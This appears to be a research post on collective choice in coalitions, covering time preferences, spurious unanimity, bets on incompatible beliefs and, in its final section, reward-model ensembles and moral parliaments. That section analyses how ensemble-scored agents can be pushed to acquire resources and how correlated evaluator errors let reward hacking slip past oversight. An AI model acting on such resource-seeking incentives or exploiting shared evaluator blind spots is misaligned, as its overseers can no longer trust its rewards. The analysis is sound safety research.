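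The members also need a reason to take part. A member might make larger demands once it knows that a failed negotiation will do less harm, so the others may refuse to join unless they can check that its demands haven't changed. Two members might each insist on a simulation that favours its own side. A member that has already bound itself to fight whenever it doesn't get its way may be unable to accept a simulated defeat.

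## Do patient and impatient members agree on investing?

Even members who trust one another completely may disagree about when to use what they have. Suppose a coalition can use 100 units of a resource now, or invest them and have 150 units in five years. A member's yearly discount factor, δ, is the value it puts today on a unit it will get in a year, so it values the investment at 150 × δ⁵. A member with a factor of 0.95 values it at about 116 and wants to invest. A member with a factor of 0.8 values it at about 49 and would rather have the 100 units now. Members prefer to invest if their factor is above about 0.92.

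Under the unanimity rule, the coalition keeps its existing plan, because the impatient member vetoes any switch from using the units to investing them, and the patient member vetoes the reverse.

### Borrowing against the future

Now suppose the members can borrow and lend as much as they like at 5 percent a year. A promise of 150 units in five years is worth about 117.5 units today (150/1.05⁵). The impatient member can vote to invest, borrow against the proceeds and have about 117.5 units to use now instead of 100. The patient member can wait for the 150 units, which is better than lending out the 100 and getting back about 128. Both vote to invest, and if each owns a share of the proceeds, they don't have to agree on when to use them.

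This is economist Irving Fisher's separation theorem. HET Website's *Irving Fisher's Theory of Investment* explains that the best investment doesn't depend on the owner's preferences or on how the owner finances it. Every investment has a value today, and any plan for using 100 units over time can also be carried out with 117.5. With a market, a dispute about timing therefore becomes a case of what Tarsney calls inclusion.

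Puu and Ruiz point out in *Investment decisions reconsidered* that the theorem requires a perfect capital market with a single interest rate. They note that Jack Hirshleifer, who developed Fisher's theory, found that the rule of maximising present value fails when borrowing costs more than lending earns. If borrowing costs 12 percent, the impatient member can raise only 85 units against the investment, so it votes no. The patient member doesn't need to borrow, so it still votes yes. The two agree only if the borrowing rate is below about 8.4 percent.

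### What the owners of a company agree on

A company's shareholders are in a similar position. Some want money soon and others are saving for old age, yet textbooks assume they all want the company to maximise profit. *On Shareholder Unanimity in Large Stock Market Economies* (Hart, 1979) gives the standard condition for such agreement. Shareholders agree on maximising profit if markets are complete, meaning people can trade claims to income at every date and in every circumstance, and if the company is too small to affect prices.

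Shareholders may disagree about investments when markets don't cover every circumstance. Suppose a company can build either a reservoir, which pays off in a drought, or a drainage system, which pays off in a flood. One shareholder is a farmer who will need money in a drought, and another has a cellar that may flood. If they can buy insurance against both events, they will both want the company to build whichever project the market values more, because each can use the profit to buy the right insurance. Without that insurance, the farmer votes for the reservoir and the other shareholder for the drainage system.

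This can work even if markets aren't complete. Zierhut and Hara (2025), in *Shareholder Unanimity*, survey several weaker conditions, including spanning, which means that investors can use the assets on the market to reproduce any pattern of returns the company could choose. Market prices then determine the value of each of the company's plans. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) showed that spanning alone doesn't guarantee unanimity if people trade shares, but it does if companies also take prices as given. When a company can move prices, its owners have other things to vote on, such as whether to sell less at a higher price, as the mushroom growers could.

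If the necessary markets are missing, the owners can still look for a compromise. In 1974, Jacques Drèze proposed that the company add up the owners' personal valuations of each plan, weighted by their shares, and choose the plan with the highest total. Zierhut and Hara explain that once trading is over, no other plan with the same initial investment could then make every owner better off, even if the owners could compensate one another. This is weaker than the agreement a complete market produces, because an individual owner may still prefer a different plan.

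Even a perfect market can't settle disputes about how a company makes its money. Hart and Zingales (2017) consider shareholders who care about side effects that the company can't fully separate from production, in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. If a coalition can earn 150 units only by paving a meadow, a member who wants to protect the meadow may vote no whatever the interest rate.

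### Members who can trade only with each other

The members of an isolated coalition have no bank, but the patient member can lend to the impatient one. Suppose they receive a fixed income every year, which they own equally and can't store. Each member's utility in a year is the logarithm of what it consumes, so an extra unit matters less to a member that already consumes a lot. If they trade at competitive prices, the patient member consumes 20 percent of the income in the first year, 58 percent after 10 years, 89 percent after 20 and 98 percent after 30. Both prefer this to each consuming half the income every year.

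The members keep trading until they put the same value on a unit next year relative to a unit now. After that, they agree on whether to make any small investment, but they may agree to reject it. For example, suppose an investment returns 1.5 units after five years per unit invested. In the first year, both members value that return at only 0.63 units today, so they reject the investment. Twenty years later, they value the same return at 1.08 units, so both vote to invest.

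In *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (2005), Gollier and Zeckhauser proved that this pattern is quite general. They describe patience by a discount rate, where a rate of 5 percent corresponds to a yearly factor of about 0.95. If a group divides its income efficiently, its discount rate is a weighted average of its members' rates, with more weight on members who are more tolerant of ups and downs in their consumption. If each member's tolerance rises with its consumption, a common assumption, the group's rate falls as the group looks further ahead.

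In one of their examples, two members have discount rates of 20 and 5 percent and hardly mind uneven consumption. The group's discount rate stays close to 20 percent for about seven years, then falls almost to 5 percent by year 12. An investment that moves income from year 2 to year 3 mainly affects the impatient member, who consumes nearly everything at that stage, while one that moves income from year 15 to year 16 mainly affects the patient member.

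Growth can also make a group more patient. Gollier and Zeckhauser show that this happens if the patient members' tolerance rises faster with consumption than the impatient members' does. Such a group might reject an investment when poor and accept the same one when richer.

Impatient members fare badly under this arrangement in the long run. Frank Ramsey conjectured in 1928 that the most patient people in a society would end up owning all its capital. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2021) reviews the later proofs. If people can borrow freely against their future income, everyone except the most patient eventually consumes nothing or almost nothing. If they can't borrow, the most patient own the capital and the others live on their wages.

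Even a tiny difference in patience can eventually give the more patient member almost all the income. If our two members had discount factors of 0.95 and 0.94, the more patient one would be consuming over 99 percent of the income after 500 years. The impatient member has good reason to accept such a deal at the start, because it gets more in the early years, which it cares about most. Later it has good reason to break the deal, so the deal depends on the members' ability to enforce promises.

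### When everyone has to consume the same thing

Members can't trade like this if they have to share what they consume. Pakhnin contrasts a village's meadow with its fishing ground. The villagers can divide the meadow into plots and let each family graze its plot at its own pace. But fish swim across any boundary, so the village has to set a single catch for everyone, even if some families want to leave more fish for later.

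One solution is the utilitarian rule, which picks the plan with the highest total utility. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, illustrate a problem with this rule using a couple, Constantine and Patience, whose daily discount factors are 0.5 and 0.8. The couple can have 10 units of utility each today or 15 each tomorrow.

| | Total for the earlier 10 | Total for the later 15 | Choice |
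|---|---|---|---|
| Today or tomorrow | 10 + 10 = 20 | 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 | Today |
| Tomorrow or the day after | 10 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 13 | 15 × (0.25 + 0.64) = 13.35 | The day after |

The couple therefore plan to wait for the 15 units if the choice comes up tomorrow, but take the 10 when tomorrow arrives. This is called present bias, and neither Constantine nor Patience has it alone. He would always take the earlier 10, and she would always wait for the 15. The couple have it because his interest in later days fades faster than hers, so her preferences count for more in choices about the distant future. Their joint discount factor is 0.65 between today and tomorrow and 0.68 between tomorrow and the day after, and it gradually approaches her 0.8.

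Our coalition would have the same problem if its two members shared everything and it maximised the sum of their utilities. It would use its 100 units now, for a total utility of 200, rather than invest them for a total of 165. Yet it would favour an identical investment that started seven or more years from now. If it repeated the calculation every year with the same weights, it would always plan to invest later and never do it.

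### Is there a better way to combine their preferences?

A theorem in the journal version of *Collective dynamic choice* (2015) shows that a different formula can't avoid the problem. Suppose each member has a constant discount factor, and the coalition ranks plans with a smooth collective utility function. The function must respect unanimity, so that if every member prefers one plan to another, the coalition does too. It must also be time-consistent, which by Jackson and Yariv's definition requires, among other things, that delaying two plans equally never changes which one the coalition prefers. If the members all have different discount factors, any function that meets both requirements copies one member's preferences.

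A coalition that compromises on a discount factor can reject a change that all its members want. Suppose one member cares only about today, another cares equally about every day, and the coalition uses a discount factor of one half. A change would give everyone 1 more unit today, 6 fewer tomorrow and 6 more the day after. Both members count this as a gain of 1, but the coalition counts it as 1 − 3 + 1.5 = −0.5 and rejects it. Jackson and Yariv prove that a coalition can make a similar mistake whenever its discount factor doesn't match any member's.

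They call such a function dictatorial, but Pakhnin points out that this is a weaker kind of dictatorship than the usual one in voting theory. A rule that always followed the member with the median discount factor would count as dictatorial, even though that member would vary from group to group.

Majority voting doesn't reliably select the median member either. Suppose a third member, with a discount factor of one half, joins the two above. The three vote on the current plan, the change just described (plan B), and a plan C that adds 2 units today, takes away 6 tomorrow and adds 3 the day after. A majority prefers B to the current plan, C to B, and the current plan to C, so the votes form a cycle. If each member had a veto, the coalition would keep its current plan, because at least one member objects to each switch.

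Pakhnin describes one way to avoid the cycle, which is to let members vote only on plans that are ideal for one of them. The median member's plan then wins. But this rule excludes compromises, including some that a majority would prefer.

### Sixty people choosing for others

Jackson and Yariv (2014) tested whether people who choose for a group show the same bias in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*. Sixty subjects at the University of California, Los Angeles each made 38 choices between two sets of payoffs for a group of three. After each choice, a computer paid another subject the chosen payoff for a randomly assigned place in the group.

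The experimenters assigned the group members imaginary discount factors and calculated what each delayed payment would be worth to them, so nobody had to wait for a payment. In one pair of choices, two members had discount factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third got 80 cents regardless. The subject first chose between 105 cents immediately, worth 105 to both members, and 160 cents one period later, worth 32 and 144 respectively. In the second choice, both payments came one period later than in the first, so the 105 was worth 21 and 95, and the 160 was worth 6 and 130.

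More than a third of the subjects took the earlier payment in the first choice and the later payment in the second. Across all choices of this kind, 75 percent of subjects were present-biased and only one of the 60 was consistent. The rest were biased towards the future or showed a mixture of inconsistencies. Just under a third of the subjects chose as if they were only adding up the payoffs, while the others also seemed to care about inequality.

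This is good evidence about how people weigh unequal payoffs, but weaker evidence about whether groups abandon their plans. In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) object that every subject made a series of one-off choices. To find out whether people reverse their decisions, an experimenter would have to let them choose a plan, carry out its first part, and then ask them to choose again.

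### Sticking to a plan

Millner and Heal also dispute the meaning of the theorem. They distinguish three properties that are easy to confuse:

- Stationarity: on any given day, postponing two plans equally doesn't change which one the coalition prefers.
- Time invariance: the coalition ranks the plans ahead of it in the same way whatever the date.
- Time consistency: if a plan is best today, the rest of it is still best tomorrow.

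Any two of stationarity, time invariance and time consistency imply the third. A coalition that gives weight to members with different discount factors can't have stationary preferences, so it must give up either time invariance or time consistency. Jackson and Yariv's definition combines stationarity with time invariance. Millner and Heal show that a coalition can keep to its plans without a dictator if its weights may change over time. For this to work, a member i with starting weight wᵢ and discount factor δᵢ must have a weight proportional to wᵢδᵢᵗ after t periods.

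Constantine and Patience could start with equal weights and move to 38 and 62 percent the next day. They would then value 15 units a day later at about 10.3, more than 10, so they would wait as planned.

Constantine loses influence just because a day has passed, which may seem unfair. Millner and Heal defend this kind of shift with the example of Ada and Bertha, 60-year-old twins who inherit equal shares of a fortune. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. Ten years later, a planner who always gives the twins equal weight would take some of Bertha's savings and give them to Ada. Most people would think this unfair to Bertha. A planner whose weights shift in the required way would leave her savings alone.

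The example is less convincing when consumption is shared, because Constantine hasn't had more than Patience in the past. The argument for shifting the weights is then that the couple agreed on a plan that reflected how little he cared about later days. Millner and Heal think fixed weights may better describe decisions by successive groups, such as generations deciding how much oil to extract. Each new generation applies its own preferences and has no reason to honour an old compromise.

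If our two members, with yearly factors of 0.95 and 0.8, start with equal weights, the patient member's weight would have to rise to 85 percent after ten years and 97 percent after 20. Alcalá (2016), in *On the time consistency of collective preferences*, derives the same rule for a group that saves and produces, and finds that everyone's weight except the most patient member's shrinks towards zero. When consumption is shared, the impatient member still benefits from it, but has less and less say in how much the coalition saves.

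A coalition whose members have vetoes can get the same result without calculating any weights. Suppose the members agree on an efficient plan at the start and follow it unless they all agree to change it. If nothing unexpected happens, no later change can benefit all of them, because an efficient plan would already include it. In year ten the impatient member will want to spend the savings, and the patient member will veto the change.

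## Can members agree on a risky acquisition for incompatible reasons?

The patient and impatient members agreed on what an investment would return, but suppose two members, A and B, disagree about the facts. Each has 11 units of compute, and someone offers to swap all their machines for a sealed crate of machines with 20 units in total. The machines in the crate can run only one member's software. If they run A's software (call this event S), A gains 9 units and B loses 11. If they run B's, A loses 11 and B gains 9.

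A thinks S has an 80 percent chance, so it expects to gain 0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 11 = 5 units. B gives S only a 20 percent chance, so it also expects to gain 5. Neither vetoes, so the coalition takes the crate, even though it loses 2 units in total whatever is inside. If the members agreed about the odds, they couldn't both expect to gain, because A needs the chance of S to be above 55 percent and B needs it below 45 percent.

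### A bridge that everyone wants

Mongin called agreement for incompatible reasons "spurious unanimity" in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015, written in 1997). The members favor the same choice only because their disagreement about the facts cancels out their disagreement about what is good.

Mongin's example is a poor country deciding whether it wants a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One group wants the country's traditional way of life to disappear, and expects the bridge to bring in enough foreign goods and people to end it. The other group treasures the old ways, but thinks the country is too small to interest the neighbour's businesses, so it expects the bridge only to make life a little more convenient. An international organisation will pay for the bridge if everyone agrees. Everyone does, but Mongin thinks their agreement gives the organisation no reason to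 build it.

He argues that anyone deciding for a group needs reasons, and that a bare preference isn't one. People may have overlooked some consequences, or may be expressing only a taste. The decision-maker therefore has to look at why the members want the bridge, and finds that their reasons contradict each other. To act on those reasons, it would have to decide which group is right, and the unanimous vote can't settle that. (Nor does the argument show that the bridge is a bad idea.)

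Such agreements are easy to construct. The two members who wanted opposite temperatures could never find a change that both would approve. But suppose the one who likes heat thinks there is a 30 percent chance of rain tomorrow, and the other thinks 20 percent. They could agree to turn the heat all the way up if it rains or a die roll comes up one or two, and all the way down otherwise. The first member puts the chance of heat at 53 percent and the second puts it at 47 percent, so each expects to do better than at 20 degrees. A system with a wider range would let them bet more, so both would vote to buy it even though their interests are exactly opposed.

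In a second version of Mongin's example, everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make the poor more comfortable. Cynics want the first effect and dislike the second, while sentimentalists want the second and regret the first. Both groups support the bridge, and Mongin calls this agreement spurious too. By that standard, much of the agreement about resources among conflicting subagents would be spurious, since they want the same money for opposing purposes. This seems too strict, because members who agree about what the money will do can each be right about what it will get them, unlike A and B, who can't both be right about the crate.

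### Why a group can't honour every agreement

The economist John Harsanyi showed that if a coalition's members have the same beliefs, it can respect all their unanimous preferences by maximising a weighted sum of their utilities. This approach can fail when members differ in both beliefs and utilities.

Suppose the coalition acts as a single agent, with one probability for S and equal weight on each member's utility. It can't match both members' probabilities, so say it uses 50 percent. Under a proposed deal, A gains 0.1 units for certain, while B loses 3 units if S happens and gains 1 unit otherwise. B expects to gain 0.2 units, so both members approve. But by the coalition's probability, B loses 1 unit on average, so the coalition rejects the deal. Giving B less weight doesn't help, because a larger gamble would cause the same conflict. To avoid every such case, the coalition has to adopt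 one member's beliefs and give the other member's utility no weight.

In *Consistent Bayesian aggregation* (1995), Mongin proved a general version of this result under some technical conditions. If the group must prefer whatever every member strictly prefers, some form of dictatorship follows. If it must also prefer any option that one member prefers and the others don't mind, it can't have a consistent ranking. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) extends the impossibility to more general kinds of preference.

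One solution is to respect fewer agreements. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) imagine two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is at least 85 percent sure that he will win. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler claim only that society shouldn't cite the gentlemen's agreement as a reason to approve the duel, not that society should stop it.

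They therefore apply the Pareto condition only to options whose outcomes every member assigns the same probabilities. If all members are indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. This holds exactly when the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. With equal weights, our coalition would give S a 50 percent chance and refuse the crate.

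Even agreement about probabilities can mislead a group whose members have private information. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it and put it back. Suppose 10 percent of the balls are white and the rest are black. Someone who draws a white ball thinks there is a 90 percent chance that exactly one of them drew white. If both say this is likely, an observer can infer that both drew white and are therefore wrong. They would both vote for an acquisition that pays off only if exactly one of them drew white, and it would certainly fail.

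In this case they could avoid the mistake by sharing their estimates before voting. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) raises the same problem for the restricted Pareto condition, and adds that anyone who knew enough about the members' beliefs to apply the condition could pool the members' information instead.

### A test for bets

Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2014), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, proposed a test that doesn't require the members to agree about any probabilities. One option no-betting-Pareto dominates another if it meets two conditions:

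- Every member it affects prefers it, given that member's own beliefs.
- There is some single set of probabilities that would make all of those members prefer it if they all believed it.

No member has to actually hold the shared belief in the second condition. A start-up can pass the test even if its founder is much more optimistic than her investor. Suppose she thinks it has a 90 percent chance of making a $10 million profit and will otherwise lose the $1 million it costs to start. She doesn't want to risk her own money. The investor gives it only a 30 percent chance, but he will put up the $1 million for half the profit because he expects to gain $800,000 on average. If he came to share her optimism, both would still want the deal.

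The crate meets the first condition but fails the second. We can check the second without knowing what A and B believe. Gilboa and colleagues prove that a suitable shared belief exists exactly when, however the affected members are weighted, the weighted total of their utilities rises in at least one possible event. With equal weights, the crate lowers the total in both events.

Vetoes stopped the stamp dealer from draining money from a committee, because some member would have objected to a losing trade. They don't prevent a loss on the crate, because both members approve the deal even though the supplier takes 22 units of compute and hands over 20. *Opening the Strategic Pandora Box* (2026) notes that a seller who can scale up such bets can collect any amount of revenue from people who disagree, even if the deal creates nothing of value. It uses a version of the no-betting test to exclude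 this revenue.

The test is lenient, though. In one of Gilboa and colleagues' examples, Abigail and Bart each have 2 units of income, which they can put into a joint project. The project pays 3 to Abigail alone in one event, 3 to Bart alone in a second, and 4 to each of them in a third. Abigail is certain the first event will happen, and Bart is certain the second will. The project passes because both would gain on average if the three events were equally likely, even though both consider the third impossible. The crate would also pass if there were any third possibility in which both members gained, and one can imagine such a possibility for most resources.

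Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, suggest a stricter rule, under which everyone must gain according to each member's beliefs. Abigail and Bart's project fails this test because her beliefs imply that he will end up with nothing.

In *No-betting Pareto under ambiguity*, Gilboa and Samuelson argue that the no-betting test may be too narrow for agents that have no exact probabilities. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that spurious unanimity can arise even among members who consider the same set of probabilities plausible. For example, suppose A and B both think the chance of S is between 20 and 80 percent. Neither can say that the crate would leave it worse off, so neither objects, but there is no probability in that range at which both would expect to gain from it.

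### Whose beliefs should count?

Duffie (2014), in *Challenges to a Policy Treatment of Speculative Trading*, asks why anyone should stop two investors from betting with each other when they know they disagree only about the odds and the bet will harm nobody else. He sees beliefs as a matter of personal taste, much like utilities, and finds the ordinary Pareto criterion more persuasive than rules that treat beliefs and utilities differently.

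He adds that choices alone can't always separate beliefs from utilities. A would make the same choices if it thought S had an even chance but cared 1.6 times as much about its compute when S happened and 0.4 times as much when it didn't. If that described A correctly, acquiring the crate would be a sensible trade between members with different needs.

A and B each act well given their own beliefs. Overruling them requires beliefs that they don't hold. Gilboa and colleagues' test doesn't identify the correct belief, but it still gives a hypothetical shared belief priority over the members' own judgement.

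Blocking bets consistently is also hard. In *Regulation of trades based on differences in beliefs*, Crès and Tvede (2018) imagine four people trading on the price of oil. Ann and Cai think a high price is likely, and Bill and Djal think it is unlikely. Cai will be poor if oil is cheap and wants insurance against that, while Djal wants insurance against expensive oil. Ann could insure Cai, and Bill could insure Djal. Each pair shares a belief, so a regulator should allow both deals, even when the pairs apply together.

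But everyone would receive the same payments if Ann bet against Bill while Cai and Djal insured each other. If the regulator must also allow either half of an approved package on its own, it has to allow the bet. Crès and Tvede prove that the only policy that meets all three conditions is to allow every trade that all the participants want.

The no-betting test violates the condition about combining deals, because no single belief lets both Ann and Bill gain, even when they trade with other people. This is a real drawback in a large coalition, where the test could reject a package of harmless deals because of members who never deal with each other.

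Ordinary unanimity is the right standard for predicting what a coalition will do, because members vote according to their own beliefs. But their vote for the crate is poor evidence that it would be useful to both of them.

### A machine that settles bets

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks what happens if members fully apply ordinary unanimity. He imagines two players, such as two nations or a couple buying a household robot, who build a machine to act for both. They choose a policy that is Pareto optimal when each judges it by their own beliefs.

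He proves that such a policy maximises a weighted sum of the players' expected utilities, with each player's expectation based on that player's own beliefs. The weights change as the machine observes the world. After observations o, player i's weight is proportional to

wᵢ × Pᵢ(o),

where wᵢ is its starting weight and Pᵢ(o) is the probability it gave to those observations, given what the machine had done. Whoever predicted better gains influence. If A and B start with equal weights, and three times in a row A gave 80 percent to what happened and B gave 20 percent, A ends up with 64 times B's weight. If the players share the same beliefs, the weights never change and the rule reduces to Harsanyi's.

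Critch illustrates this with a robot that divides a cake between two owners, Alice and Bob. Each gets 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice is 90 percent sure the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 percent sure it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the whole cake when it looks red and Bob the whole cake when it looks green, each expects 27 units instead of the 20 from sharing. No robot that puts fixed weights on their utilities can do as well for both.

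This is another bet on incompatible beliefs. Whatever the colour, the owners' total utility is 30 instead of the 40 they would get from sharing. The bet also fails the no-betting test against sharing, because it is better for Alice only if the chance of red is above two-thirds and better for Bob only if that chance is below one-third. So a coalition that takes every opportunity its members unanimously favour will make bets that the test rejects.

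Critch assumes that the players know each other's beliefs and have stopped learning from them. He considers this unrealistic if Bob has seen something that Alice hasn't. She might then do better by trading some of her weight for his information than by betting against him. The players must also be able to bind themselves to the agreement, because once the cake looks green, Alice would rather share it.

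### Agreement that doesn't depend on who is right

Members often have to bet on who will control a resource. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes two camps that both support a two-thirds majority rule because each believes that more than two-thirds of voters are on its side. Similar confidence would have changed the vote in the earlier example, where two members expected a destructive fight over new compute and vetoed the expansion because each had only an even chance of winning. If each had been 80 percent sure of winning the 9 units left after the fight, each would have expected 7.2 units, more than the 5 it already had, and both would have approved. The coalition would then have ended up with 9 units instead of 10.

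Members will agree to an offer whatever beliefs they share only if no member loses in any possible event. If a member would lose in some event, that member would refuse the offer when they were all certain the event would happen. The table compares the crate with two other offers for A and B's original 22 units.

| Offer | Changes for A and B if S | Changes for A and B if not S | Shared chances of S at which both gain |
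|---|---|---|---|
| 20 units that only one member can use | +9, −11 | −11, +9 | None |
| 30 units that only one member can use | +19, −11 | −11, +19 | Between 37 and 63 percent |
| 30 units that both can use, split equally | +4, +4 | +4, +4 | Any |

The second offer passes the no-betting test, but B would veto it if B shared A's belief that S has an 80 percent chance. Only the third offer is robust, because neither member has to be right about S.

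Members who disagree strongly enough may still turn down the robust offer. If A and B had to choose between the first offer and the third, each would expect to gain 5 units from the first and 4 from the third. Both would therefore choose the first offer, the crate, even though it leaves them with 20 units between them and the machines would give them 30.

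## Do reward-model ensembles and moral parliaments remove the incentive to acquire resources?

AI developers often train a language model using a reward model, a second network that learns from people's comparisons of answers to predict which ones they will prefer. Training pushes the language model towards answers the reward model scores highly. A reward-model ensemble combines the scores of several reward models. A moral parliament is a proposed way for an agent to decide what to do when it is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates, who bargain and vote.

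Both designs make one agent answer to several evaluators, much like a coalition. This can only stop the agent from doing things that at least one evaluator rates poorly. It therefore can't stop the agent from gathering resources if every evaluator rates that highly, even though no evaluator's goals can be fully met.

### When every score rises

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested three ways to combine the scores that several reward models give to an answer:

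- the mean of the scores;
- the minimum, which is the lowest score any member gives;
- the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and λ sets the strength of the penalty for disagreement.

If every member scores a plan to acquire resources higher than the alternative, the plan also has the higher mean score. Its minimum score is higher too, because the member that gives the plan its lowest score gives the alternative an even lower one. The plan also wins under any rule where the combined score rises whenever one member's score rises and the others stay the same, because changing the members' scores one at a time from the alternative's to the plan's raises the combined score at every step.

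A penalty for disagreement can break this pattern. The table shows how the combined score changes when both members gain, and when the first gains but the second loses.

| Rule | (1, 1) to (1.2, 3) | (1, 3) to (1.2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 to 2.1 | 2 to 1.6 |
| Minimum | 1 to 1.2 | 1 to 1.2 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1 to 1.70 | 1.5 to 1.52 |
| Mean minus twice the variance | 1 to 0.48 | 0 to 1.28 |

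With a penalty of twice the variance, the agent rejects a change that benefits both members. The mean rises to 2.1, but the variance rises from 0 to 0.81, which adds a penalty of 1.62. In general, raising one member's score lowers the combined score if that member is already more than 1/(2λ) above the mean.

Coste and colleagues reported results for much milder penalties, with λ at 0.5 or 0.1, and neither would block this acquisition. But the effect of λ depends on the scale of the scores. If we triple all the scores, the variance grows ninefold, and a λ of 0.5 would block it.

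The exception is a weak safeguard because it penalises unequal gains rather than acquisition itself. It would still allow a move from (1, 1) to (2, 2). An agent that already had (1.2, 3) would give up resources to return to (1, 1), leaving both members worse off. And if the agent can hold back some of the second member's gain, it will acquire the resources and aim for (1.2, 1.7), which has a combined score of about 1.33.

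Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, trace the exception to an approximation. They derive all three rules from a single formula:

−β log(average of e^(−R/β)),

where R is a member's score. With a very large β this gives the mean, and with a very small β it gives the minimum. Subtracting a multiple of the variance approximates the formula, and is exact if the scores follow a bell curve. When β is small, the approximation can fall below every member's score, as 0.48 does. The full formula, with the matching β of 0.25, gives (1.2, 3) a combined score of about 1.37. It rises with each member's score, so it has no exception.

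### What ensembles are for

Researchers developed reward-model ensembles to deal with a different problem, over-optimization. A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons and makes mistakes. With enough training against the reward model, the language model learns to give answers that exploit those mistakes, so its scores keep rising while its answers get worse.

Coste and colleagues studied it with a large "gold" reward model that stood in for human judgement. The gold model labelled the comparisons used to train five smaller reward models, which differed only in their random seeds. In some runs, the researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. They then generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest combined score.

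With the flipped labels, the ensembles chose answers that scored up to about 75 percent better on the gold model than those that single reward models chose. The mean still led to over-optimization, but the minimum and the variance penalty didn't. When the researchers trained the language model with reinforcement learning, they also needed a small penalty for drifting from the original model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which made the answers significantly worse.

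Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, were less optimistic after working with human preference data. They trained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. In one test, either a single reward model or an ensemble of five picked the best of several generated summaries of a Reddit post. A larger reward model scored the chosen summary higher than an ordinary one 85.3 percent of the time when a single reward model had picked it, 87.3 percent when the ensemble came from the same language model, and 90 percent when its members came from different ones.

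But the members of the ensembles shared some mistakes. About 8 percent of answers in the data for training a helpful assistant contained lists. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the language model's answers did. Summaries doubled in length. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that disagreement between members can reveal uncertainty about answers similar to their training examples, but that all the members can be wrong in the same way about very different ones. Reinforcement learning can push the language model towards those unfamiliar answers, where the members' agreement hides the mistake.

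### Why shared errors survive

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the mathematics. Suppose each evaluator's error is the sum of a shared part, c, and an independent part, u. If we average J evaluators, the variance of the remaining error is

Var(c) + Var(u)/J.

Adding evaluators shrinks the second term but not the first, the shared error. Penalizing disagreement between evaluators doesn't reduce the shared error either, because disagreement depends only on u. The scores alone can't reveal the shared error, because every evaluator would give the same score if the answer were one point worse and the shared error one point larger. Detecting it requires outside evidence about quality or further assumptions.

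Afrin and Shihab also bound how much a search can exploit the remaining error. The bound grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of answers searched, so going from 100 answers to 10,000 raises it by about 41 percent.

Shared errors seem to be common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more similar errors among accurate models, and among models with the same developer or architecture. Using models from several developers may not help much, though, because *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that evaluators from different providers were about as correlated as evaluators from the same one.

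*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families and found them worth about two independent votes. By a formula that Afrin and Shihab use, nine models would be worth two votes if the average correlation between their errors were about 0.44. At that correlation, no number of evaluators could be worth more than 2.3 independent ones.

In an experiment from *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model was trained on school maths problems. Four models, including the one in training, evaluated its solutions, and their average score served as the reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with more training it fell while the reward kept rising.

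Even perfect evaluators wouldn't remove the incentive to acquire resources, because resources may really serve the goal of a member that scores them highly. Combining the scores can even rank resources first when no member does. Suppose each of ten members has a project that is worth 10 points to it and nothing to the others, while some extra money would be worth 2 points to each of them. Every member would choose its own project over the money. But each project has a mean score of 1 and the money has a mean score of 2, so an ensemble that uses the mean chooses the money. An ensemble that uses the minimum score also chooses the money, by 2 to 0.

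This assumes that the agent can later spend the money in a way that gives all ten members their 2 points.

### From single answers to long plans

Coste and colleagues' reward models scored one short answer at a time. An answer might recommend buying servers, but the language model wouldn't have them for the next prompt. We can therefore learn little from their experiments about whether an ensemble would encourage an agent to acquire resources.

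The incentive to acquire resources arises when an early step affects what the agent can do later. Suppose two reward models score each step of a two-step plan, and the agent adds up the lower of the two scores at each step. If it spends both steps on what the two models reward, it gets (1, 1) twice, for a total of 2. If it spends the first step acquiring tools, it gets (0, 0) and then (3, 3), for a total of 3. It will therefore acquire the tools, even though neither model rewards acquiring them.

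The result can change if designers combine the scores over the whole plan instead of at each step. Suppose a faster machine can serve only one member at a time, so the two members' scores would be (4, 0) and then (0, 4). Each member's total would be 4 instead of 2, so an agent that compares plans by the lower total will choose the machine. But the lower score at each step is 0, so an agent that adds up those minimums will refuse it. It refuses because the members would have to take turns, and it would accept a machine that served both at once.

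### Delegates for moral theories

Nick Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed the idea with Toby Ord. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) give each moral theory delegates in proportion to how likely the agent thinks the theory is to be true. The delegates bargain as if each option's chance of winning will equal its share of the votes, so they have a reason to make deals with even small minorities. They don't know that the agent will take the option with the most votes.

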